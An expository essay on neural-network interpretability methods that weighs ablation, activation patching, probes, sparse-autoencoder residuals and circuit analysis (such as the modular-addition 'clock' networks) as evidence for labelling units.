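Selective units may be most useful early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the images and then fell. Removing selective units did more damage then than later, though removing random units did even more damage throughout training. Penalising selectivity from the start lowered final accuracy, but penalising it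 only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from the start of training. Selective units remained more important than random units only in the last group of layers. This weakens the argument that training wouldn't produce a detector the network doesn't use, since a unit can become selective while that is useful and stay partly selective afterwards.

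### What removal can miss

Removing units one at a time can make important units look unused. Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), the larger of two units' activations, and both units carry the same signal. If a = b = 8, removing either unit leaves the output at 8, but removing both brings it to 0.

Real networks have a lot of this duplication. ResNet has many airplane units, and the image generator often drew large windows while a unit that matched windows was inactive. Zhou and colleagues also removed units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

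Duplication may explain some of the conflicting results about selectivity. Amjad and colleagues (2018), whom Leavitt and Morcos cite, removed single units and got results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. But when they removed many units together, selectivity seemed to help the network. Nobody can test every combination, because 512 units form 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or more. So researchers have to choose the order in which they remove units, and the result depends partly on that order.

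Later layers can also make up for a missing component. Makelov and colleagues cite a study of language models by McGrath and colleagues (2023), in which later components that normally do little became active when an earlier one was removed. For example, if a component adds 3 to the score of the right word, and a later one adds 2 once the first is removed, the score falls by only 1. The experiment then misses two-thirds of what the first component normally contributes.

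Removing a unit can also exaggerate its importance. If a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from this unusual value rather than the lost information.

No replacement value is safe for every unit. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average harmed performance significantly more than replacing it with zero. One possible reason is that many units seldom take their average value. For example, a unit that is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

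### Changing only the concept

Even when removal works as intended, it shows only that the unit matters. The bed unit may help AlexNet recognise bedrooms because it detects beds. But it may also respond to pillows or to any large soft surface, and the network may rely on that activity. Setting the unit to zero removes all of its activity, so accuracy on bedrooms would fall in either case.

Seeing which classes lose accuracy when a unit is removed can help narrow down what the unit detects. One of the units that Zhou and colleagues removed responds to trade signs on a white background. The classes that lost the most accuracy were ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common apart from lettering. A label such as "vehicle" would explain the first two but not the third.

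Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, ask for hypotheses that make falsifiable predictions. A weak hypothesis predicts only that if selective units are important, researchers will find some. A count of detectors tests only this prediction. A better hypothesis predicts that removing the units will lower accuracy. A strong one predicts that removing curve-selective units will lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that the loss will be larger for more selective units. It should also be tested against an alternative, such as the hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of units, which predicts that removing a curve-selective combination would do more damage than removing single units.

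The most specific test changes only the concept's value inside the network. For the bed unit, a researcher could take a photograph of a bedroom and make a copy in which the bed has been edited out. After running both, the researcher runs the original again, this time with the bed unit's activation from the edited copy. All the other units in the layer keep their original values. If the network uses the unit to detect beds, the score for "bedroom" should move towards the score of the edited photograph:

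share carried by the unit = (S_original − S_swapped) / (S_original − S_edited)

If the scores were 6 for the original, 2 for the edited copy and 5 after the swap, the unit would account for a quarter of the bed's effect. A good control is to edit the wallpaper instead of the bed. Copying the unit's activation from that version should barely change the score.

Researchers call such a swap activation patching or an interchange intervention. To score many swaps at once, they write down a simple model of how the network might solve the task and use it to predict the answer after each swap. The proportion of swaps where the network's answer matches the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) explains that at 100% the simple model is a faithful account of the network's behaviour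 under the swaps performed. In practice, researchers estimate this accuracy from a random sample of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out a further assumption, that different concepts occupy different units. If the bed unit also responds to sofas, a swap between two unedited photographs may carry over information about both.

Single neurons in GPT-2 XL failed this test in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Tigges and colleagues' repair test addresses the same question by replacing a neuron's activation with estimates based on its description. Unlike a count, this connects the description with the neuron's effect on the model. But the repair test uses ordinary text, so it can't separate concepts that usually occur together as well as a pair of edited inputs can.

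### Information that is present but not used

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) splits a language model in the same way as g(f(x)) and distinguishes the information its neurons encode from the information the rest of the model uses. To find encoded information, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a property such as grammatical gender from the neurons' activations. A successful probe shows that the neurons encode the information, but the model may not use it.

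To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons themselves in a multilingual version of BERT. The model's input included the word that it had to output, so normally it only had to reproduce the word. A successful change of gender would make it produce the same word in the other gender, such as the Spanish "roja" instead of "rojo". They moved each chosen neuron's activation *h* towards the other gender:

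h′ = h + α(q_new − q_old)

Here q_new and q_old are the neuron's average activations on words of the new and the old gender, and α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. When they shifted the 50 top-ranked neurons in layer 2, the model made errors on 49% of words. About three-quarters of these errors (37% of all words) were of the intended kind, the right word in the wrong gender. When they set the same 50 neurons to zero, the model made errors on only 1% of words, none of the intended kind. In most of their tests, they could set about 400 of the layer's 768 neurons to zero without affecting the output.

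Someone who had only set the neurons to zero would have concluded that they don't matter. But the shift was too large to show that the model normally depends on them. The highest-ranked neuron had an α of 8. If it averaged 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, the shift would be 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, taking a typical masculine value from 0.2 to 2.6, far above the feminine average. Smaller shifts changed the gender less often. The shift results therefore show that these neurons can control gender fairly specifically, while the results with zero suggest that the model can work without them.

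Antverg and Belinkov also compared three ways of ranking neurons. The ranking that gave probes the best small sets of neurons was usually weaker at finding neurons that changed the output. The simplest ranking, by the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two genders, was worse for probes but usually best at finding neurons that changed the output. So the neurons from which a researcher can most easily read a concept are not always the ones the model uses. A count of detectors relies on the same kind of evidence as a probe, so it may single out the wrong units.

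### When copying activations misleads

Copying an activation from another input avoids values as extreme as these, but it can mislead when researchers copy along a combination of units. The three-unit network shows how. For an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Take the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Copying from the second input to the first along this direction adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

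0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, so the combination seems to carry the input, even though h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0 in normal operation. The swap takes a difference that exists only in h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which does affect the output. Copying h₁ and h₂ whole, separately or together, leaves the output at 1, so this problem affects tests of learned features and other combinations more than tests of single neurons.

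Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced how layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to later layers, and found that a block of neurons in layer 8 contributed very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched this block for the direction that did most to make the model prefer the wrong name when the activity along it was copied from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds.

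| What they copied | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

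A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The ineffective part of a direction is the part that later weights cancel out. The block has plenty of room for such a part because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers. Copying one direction in the block had far more effect than copying the whole block, and removing the ineffective part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

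Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for such cases and regard them as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also think a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers shows that the search found nothing, since they changed about 85% of answers in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference because several components contribute to the answer, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

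Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for an ineffective part can reject a direction that does carry the signal. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal in the three-unit network. When Wu and colleagues remove the ineffective part of h₃'s direction and copy along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is only 1.8 instead of 5. The output is too low because they leave the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define copying with directions of length 1, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the swap adds (4/√5) × √5 = 4, so the output is 5. The misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ has the same remainder and also gives 5. The example therefore doesn't refute the check, but it shows that the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this small.

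Much of the disagreement is about whether a direction that can change behaviour must also carry the signal in normal operation. It must if the goal is to judge a label, because the label is supposed to describe what the network ordinarily does. Swapping the value along a direction is more convincing if copying the whole component also has an effect. The test also needs a baseline, because partly random autoencoders did about as well as trained ones at causal editing.

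### Fitting the claim to the experiment

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's parts into three levels. The lowest is association, where a part's activity goes together with something else. The next is intervention, where changing the part changes the output on average. The highest is counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A description that predicts when a feature is active, however accurately, is therefore evidence of association and doesn't confirm that the feature has a causal role.

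Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. Words such as "encodes" often cause this, because they can mean either that a probe can find the information or that the model uses it. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

These tests also distinguish activations that are sufficient to change an answer from those that are necessary for it. If copying some activations changes the answer, they are sufficient to change it, but the network may have other ways to produce the same answer. For example, shifting the neurons for Spanish gender changed the output, but setting them to zero did not.

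Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims the hardest to verify, such as the claim that AlexNet would not have classified a particular photograph as a bedroom if the bed unit had been inactive. Such a claim seems easier to check for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can run the same photograph again with the unit set to zero. But the researcher has to decide what else may change. The network may still output "bedroom" if later units are free to compensate, but it may not if they are held at their original values. A counterfactual claim therefore has to specify whether later units can change.

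The bed unit's match with labelled images supports the claim that it responds to beds. The removal experiment supports the further claim that AlexNet recognises bedrooms and youth hostels less well without the unit. A researcher would need something like the swap with an edited photograph to claim that AlexNet uses the unit to detect beds. A count of detectors supports only the first of these claims, however many units it includes.

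## Measuring what the labelled units leave out

Even if experiments confirm every label in a layer, the labelled units may contribute only a small part of what the layer does. For example, if removing any one of 90 labelled units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and removing any one of 10 unlabelled units lowers it by 3 points, the individual drops add up to 39 points, and the labelled units account for 9 of them, or 23%.

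Adding up the losses from removing single units doesn't really give the loss from removing them together, because units duplicate one another. Researchers therefore keep some of the units, set all the others to zero at once, and measure how well the network still performs. Bau and colleagues kept 20 units that were nearly enough for recognising ski resorts, and accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

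Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its average loss over a large amount of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. A lower loss means better predictions.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few sub-networks, called experts, which together have 4,096 neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

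A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the model may not be able to do without 92.2% of its neurons. If all 4,096 neurons were in the top 320 equally often, each would be there on 7.8% of tokens, and the model would need every one of them.

The test also ranks activations by strength, regardless of whether anyone can label the neurons. To find out what Cammarata's 90% estimate leaves out, a researcher would have to set the other 10% of neuron poles to zero and measure the loss.

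An average can hide much worse predictions on particular kinds of text. A rise of 0.058 per token could come from tiny changes everywhere, or from a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100. In the second case, the probability of the right answer on those tokens would fall by a factor of about 330. The figure may therefore depend on which prompts and documents Tigges and colleagues used, a question testingthewaters also raised.

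### The same test on 23 models

inneratom-ai reversed the test. Instead of fixing the number of neurons and measuring the loss, the group fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons.

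In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high (36 × 21.5/37.9). The number rose in every dense family:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
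| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% is stricter for them in absolute terms. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, their losses can rise by at most 0.087 and 0.058. The strongest activations are also not always the most useful, and a better way of choosing activations might need fewer. The numbers are therefore upper bounds on what each model needs, though only a far better method would reduce 286,000 to a small number.

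The group also recalculated the result for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Each layer of that model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, the share of active neurons kept under their rule is about 18%, not 7.8%. This would fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. Tigges and colleagues' figure is correct for the neurons they tested, but it makes the model look sparser than it is.

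Neurons inside experts also look unusually selective, because their strongest activations fall on few different tokens. This may be due to the router. If a router sent an expert only punctuation, every neuron in that expert would respond most strongly to a few punctuation marks, however it would have responded to other tokens. To check, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in these models comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, so the result may differ there.

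A label can still be useful if a neuron is selective because of the router, since in normal operation the neuron receives only the tokens the router sends. But the label then describes the router and the neuron together, and a different label might fit the neuron if the router sent it other tokens.

These numbers make it impractical for a person to read a large model one unit at a time. Someone who spent a minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 600 eight-hour days to read what the largest Gemma 3 model does with a single token. The next token would require a different, though presumably overlapping, set. Software can look up the labels much faster, and a question about one narrow behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. But even a small percentage of active neurons can require a long explanation, and in these model families the explanation gets longer as the models grow.

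### What sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce

Researchers who count neurons can at least list the ones they haven't labelled. A sparse autoencoder also leaves something that belongs to no feature. If a layer's activations are *x* and the autoencoder's version of them is x̂, the remainder is

e = x − x̂

A count of interpretable features leaves out all of *e*, even if every feature in the dictionary has a good label.

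Researchers usually report how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reproduces, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can be very misleading. In many language models, a few numbers in the running total become enormous on certain tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for nearly all of the variation in a middle layer. If that direction's share is *w*, then

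total missed = w × (share missed along that direction) + (1 − w) × (share missed elsewhere)

Suppose that *w*, the share of the variation along the main direction, is 0.999, and that the autoencoder reproduces this direction perfectly but misses a third of everything else. It then misses only 0.001 × 0.33, or 0.03%, of the total variation. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, which reproduced 99.96% of the variation but missed 33% of what lay outside the main direction.

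The same direction affects which features seem to matter. About 1% of the features accounted for 2 to 66 times their share of the total damage when features were removed one at a time. But Delisle and Tan found that these features were mostly artifacts of a particular training run. When they retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder from a different starting point, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

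The reason is that an autoencoder can build the main direction in many ways. One run might add the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) to get (1.2, 0), where the second numbers cancel. Another might use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Removing one feature of such a pair leaves the other's second number uncancelled, which harms the model. In four models, removing only the part of each feature outside the main direction caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. When Delisle and Tan took the main direction out before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%. A researcher who finds a few very important features should therefore check that they recur before concluding that the network depends on them.

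The share of variation an autoencoder reproduces is also a poor guide to how well the model performs when the reproduced activations replace the originals. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of them reproduced a large share of the variation, but the model running on the reproduced activations recovered much less of its original performance in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers.

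The remainder contains regular structure that the autoencoders missed, so it can't be dismissed as random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of *e* from *x* with a simple weighted sum. Some of this half was probably features that a larger dictionary would include. The other half stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on it produced less interpretable features. Yet it still affects the model's performance, since each half raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

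How much of the remainder is predictable depends on the autoencoder's training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised autoencoders left a smaller remainder, and less of it was predictable. Someone who wants to know what a dictionary leaves out therefore has to measure it on the kind of text they care about.

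In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) measured how the remainder affects the outputs of a model with three billion weights. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version changed the output probabilities about three times as much as a random change of the same size. This gap may come from the choice of comparison, rather than from autoencoders missing exactly what the model needs most. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work on an earlier finding of this kind, in which the gap disappeared with a fairer comparison. The researchers moved the activations along the difference between two real activations, instead of in a random direction. Models are evidently less sensitive to changes that never occur in practice, and the remainder acts more like a realistic change.

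Some researchers now measure how much of a model's computation passes through the remainder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two such scores. Both are based on tracing, for a given prompt, how the input influences the output through features and through "error nodes", which stand for the remainder and can't be inspected. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error node. Replacement can be much lower than completeness. If 80% of the influence avoids error nodes at each of three steps, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

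Neurons have an advantage on the replacement score because a full set of them leaves no remainder and scores 1.0. When the number of active units is limited, the result depends on the method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are models trained to imitate a whole layer with a few active features. With 10 to 100 active units, one set of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not. The replacement score is only an upper limit on what labels cover, because the features it includes may have no labels.

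### Important units without everyday names

Some of the units that a count leaves out are important to the model but don't correspond to any subject in the text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a clear example, entropy neurons, in the last layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any word over another. Training normally shrinks weights that aren't useful, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the neurons affected the output in some other way.

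They found that entropy neurons act through normalisation, which rescales the model's running total to a standard size just before the model computes a score for each word. These neurons add to the total in directions that barely affect the scores. Suppose the part of the total that determines the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total then has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Rescaling it to length 3 multiplies everything by 3/5, including the part that determines the scores. If the only two candidate words had scores of 4 and 2, they now have 2.4 and 1.2. The first word's probability falls from 88% to 77%, but it is still the model's first choice.

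To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding it constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, some of which lost most of their effect. They also found neurons that make all common words more likely and all rare words less likely, or the reverse.

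Entropy neurons help control how confident a model is in its predictions, but most counts of interpretable units would probably leave them out. The passages that activate an entropy neuron most strongly may not share a subject, and a researcher who removed the neuron and checked only whether the model's top prediction changed would see almost no effect. When text repeats itself, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which reduces its loss when that prediction is wrong.

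Autoencoders have similar units. Most features are active on few tokens, but some are active on a large share of them, and researchers had wondered whether these were faults of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this by removing these features' directions from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no such features, so the signal had come from the model. Some of the original features tracked a token's position, and others were connected with regulating confidence. A third group reproduced the main direction of the activations, which dominated Delisle and Tan's scores.

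### When the count becomes the target

If a network has too few interpretable units, an obvious remedy is to design it to have more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this with language models. They replaced the fixed function that each neuron applies with one called SoLU, in which the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each activation by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A pattern spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors putting each feature in its own neuron.

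Members of the team spent a minute or two judging whether each neuron was interpretable, without knowing which model it came from. They looked at about 20 passages that activated the neuron strongly and passed it if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They tested 60 neurons from each version, so this smaller rise amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance.

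SoLU on its own made the models perform like models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after it, but they later suspected that this step also undid part of SoLU's intended effect. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern to a quarter of its size, normalisation can enlarge it again before the next layer receives it. The raters judged activations from before the normalisation, where such a pattern was almost invisible.

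One member of the team looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew what to expect, so it is suggestive at most. Still, it may explain how the count could rise while part of the computation became harder to see. Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU an improvement overall because it helped them understand many neurons they had made no progress with before.

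They later became more pessimistic about the count itself. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially when researchers train models so that strong activations have a clear meaning. A count based on the examples that activate each neuron most strongly may be a reasonable guide to an ordinary network but a poor guide to one designed to score well on it.

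We have less reason for this suspicion when the count rises as a side effect, as Cammarata reports for newer networks. Mixture-of-experts models are a similar case, since developers use them mainly to save computation. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (*The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026) found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers, and that the gap grew as the routing became sparser. But some of this clarity may come from how the router sorts tokens, as the k-means check showed for two other models.

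Other recent designs build in sparsity from the start, either by keeping most of the weights at zero or by allowing only a few neurons in a layer to act on each token. In the second design, the unselected neurons contribute exactly zero, so their weak activations can't carry information, as they may have done with SoLU. Information could still be spread over combinations of the selected neurons, or move to parts of the model that the count doesn't cover. To check, researchers could keep only the neurons they have labelled and measure the loss, using the activations that the next layer actually receives.

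Even a correct label for every neuron in a model such as GPT-3, which has millions of them, would not give people an overall picture of what the model does. Elhage and colleagues raised this problem in 2022.

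## Explaining how the units work together

Even if every label is correct and the network uses every labelled unit, labels alone don't explain how the network gets from its input to its output, because they don't show how the units are organised.

People can also understand a system whose parts have no everyday names. A small network that does arithmetic is the best-studied case. Conversely, researchers can use standard experiments to attach plausible labels to the parts of a 1970s computer chip without explaining how the chip works.

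### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112, the network has to output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

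It does this much as people add hours on a clock. Each number becomes a position on a circle, and adding means turning further round. For a frequency *k*, each step of 1 turns by the angle w = 2πk/113. The network first converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

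sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

On an ordinary clock with 12 positions, each step is 30 degrees, so a = 10 is at 300 degrees and b = 3 is at 90 degrees. The first angle has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and the second has cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The angle with those values is 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

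With only this frequency, the neighbouring answers score almost as well as the right one. Adding a second frequency, with steps of 150 degrees, separates them:

| Answer *c* | Score with 30-degree steps | Score with 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To check their account of it, they replaced the activation of 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula built from the sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. They also found that the output depends on just ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it from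 almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. This improvement is tiny in absolute terms, because the network was already almost perfect, but it suggests that what the account leaves out is mostly noise.

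Nanda and colleagues also used the account to follow the network through training. The network's accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then rose suddenly, a phenomenon called grokking. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that most of the circuit had formed before the rise.

### The choice of vocabulary

Counting only the units that match everyday concepts would turn up almost none in this network. One of its neurons follows a wave of frequency 42, which repeats every 2.7 numbers. Such a wave peaks near 0, 3, 5, 8, 11 and 13, and no ordinary word describes that set.

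Whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends on the list of concepts, and researchers have to know what to put on it. If the list includes "wave of frequency *k*", 85% of the neurons match a concept, since a single frequency accounts for most of the variation in each of those 433 neurons. Someone who defends counting could fairly reply that the units only seemed uninterpretable because the list was too narrow. But "frequency 14" describes 44 different neurons equally well, and none of those 44 labels includes the identity that turns two angles into their sum.

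Modular multiplication shows how much a count can depend on this choice. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it seem to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. If each number is written as a power of a fixed base, multiplication becomes addition of the exponents. For example, using remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the numbers are ordered by these exponents instead of by size, the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clean groups. A count for the same network would therefore be low when the numbers are ordered by exponent and high when they are ordered by size.

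### What later studies revised

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Later work has confirmed that the network uses the waves but changed the account of how it combines them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the layer of neurons produces the required sines and cosines.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some very similar networks seem to use another method. Instead of adding angles, these networks average the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and doubling 2 gives the right answer, 4. The midpoint of 0 and 4 also lies towards 2 but nearer the centre, so the signal is weaker. The midpoint of 11 and 5, which should also give 4, is exactly at the centre and points nowhere. The "Pizza" score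 therefore has an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single frequency in one network, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, while the original "Clock" formula explained about 75%. An explanation can therefore account for about three-quarters of this variation and still describe the wrong method.

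In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that each first-layer neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, which is a simpler form than the products of waves Nanda and colleagues had described. The two findings are partly compatible, because McCracken and colleagues measured the neuron's sum before a fixed function sets negative values to zero, and Nanda and colleagues measured the result afterwards.

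Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared all the neurons of one frequency as a group. The Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, arranged their inputs in the same disc-like shape as the Pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

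These revisions have not changed the evidence that the network depends on five frequencies, or the account of the form of its output. They have changed the explanation of the step in the middle, even though this is one of the smallest and most carefully studied networks in the field. Researchers should expect to make such mistakes more often in a large language model, where nobody knows the correct method in advance.

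### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. According to Communications of the ACM, 186 transistors stopped just one game. The experiment would seem to support calling some of these "Donkey Kong transistors".

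Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none is specific to one game. Donkey Kong might fail without a certain transistor because it is the only one of the three games that needs a particular sum when it starts.

Engineers explain the chip differently. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two stored numbers, the arithmetic logic unit adds them. That unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of adders for single digits, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Most of this explanation is about groups of transistors.

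More data did not help Jonas and Kording, who had the microprocessor's complete wiring diagram and could record the state of every transistor. An automatic method sorted the transistors into types by their connections. Some types made sense, such as transistors that store a digit, but they brought Jonas and Kording no closer to the explanation that engineering students learn.

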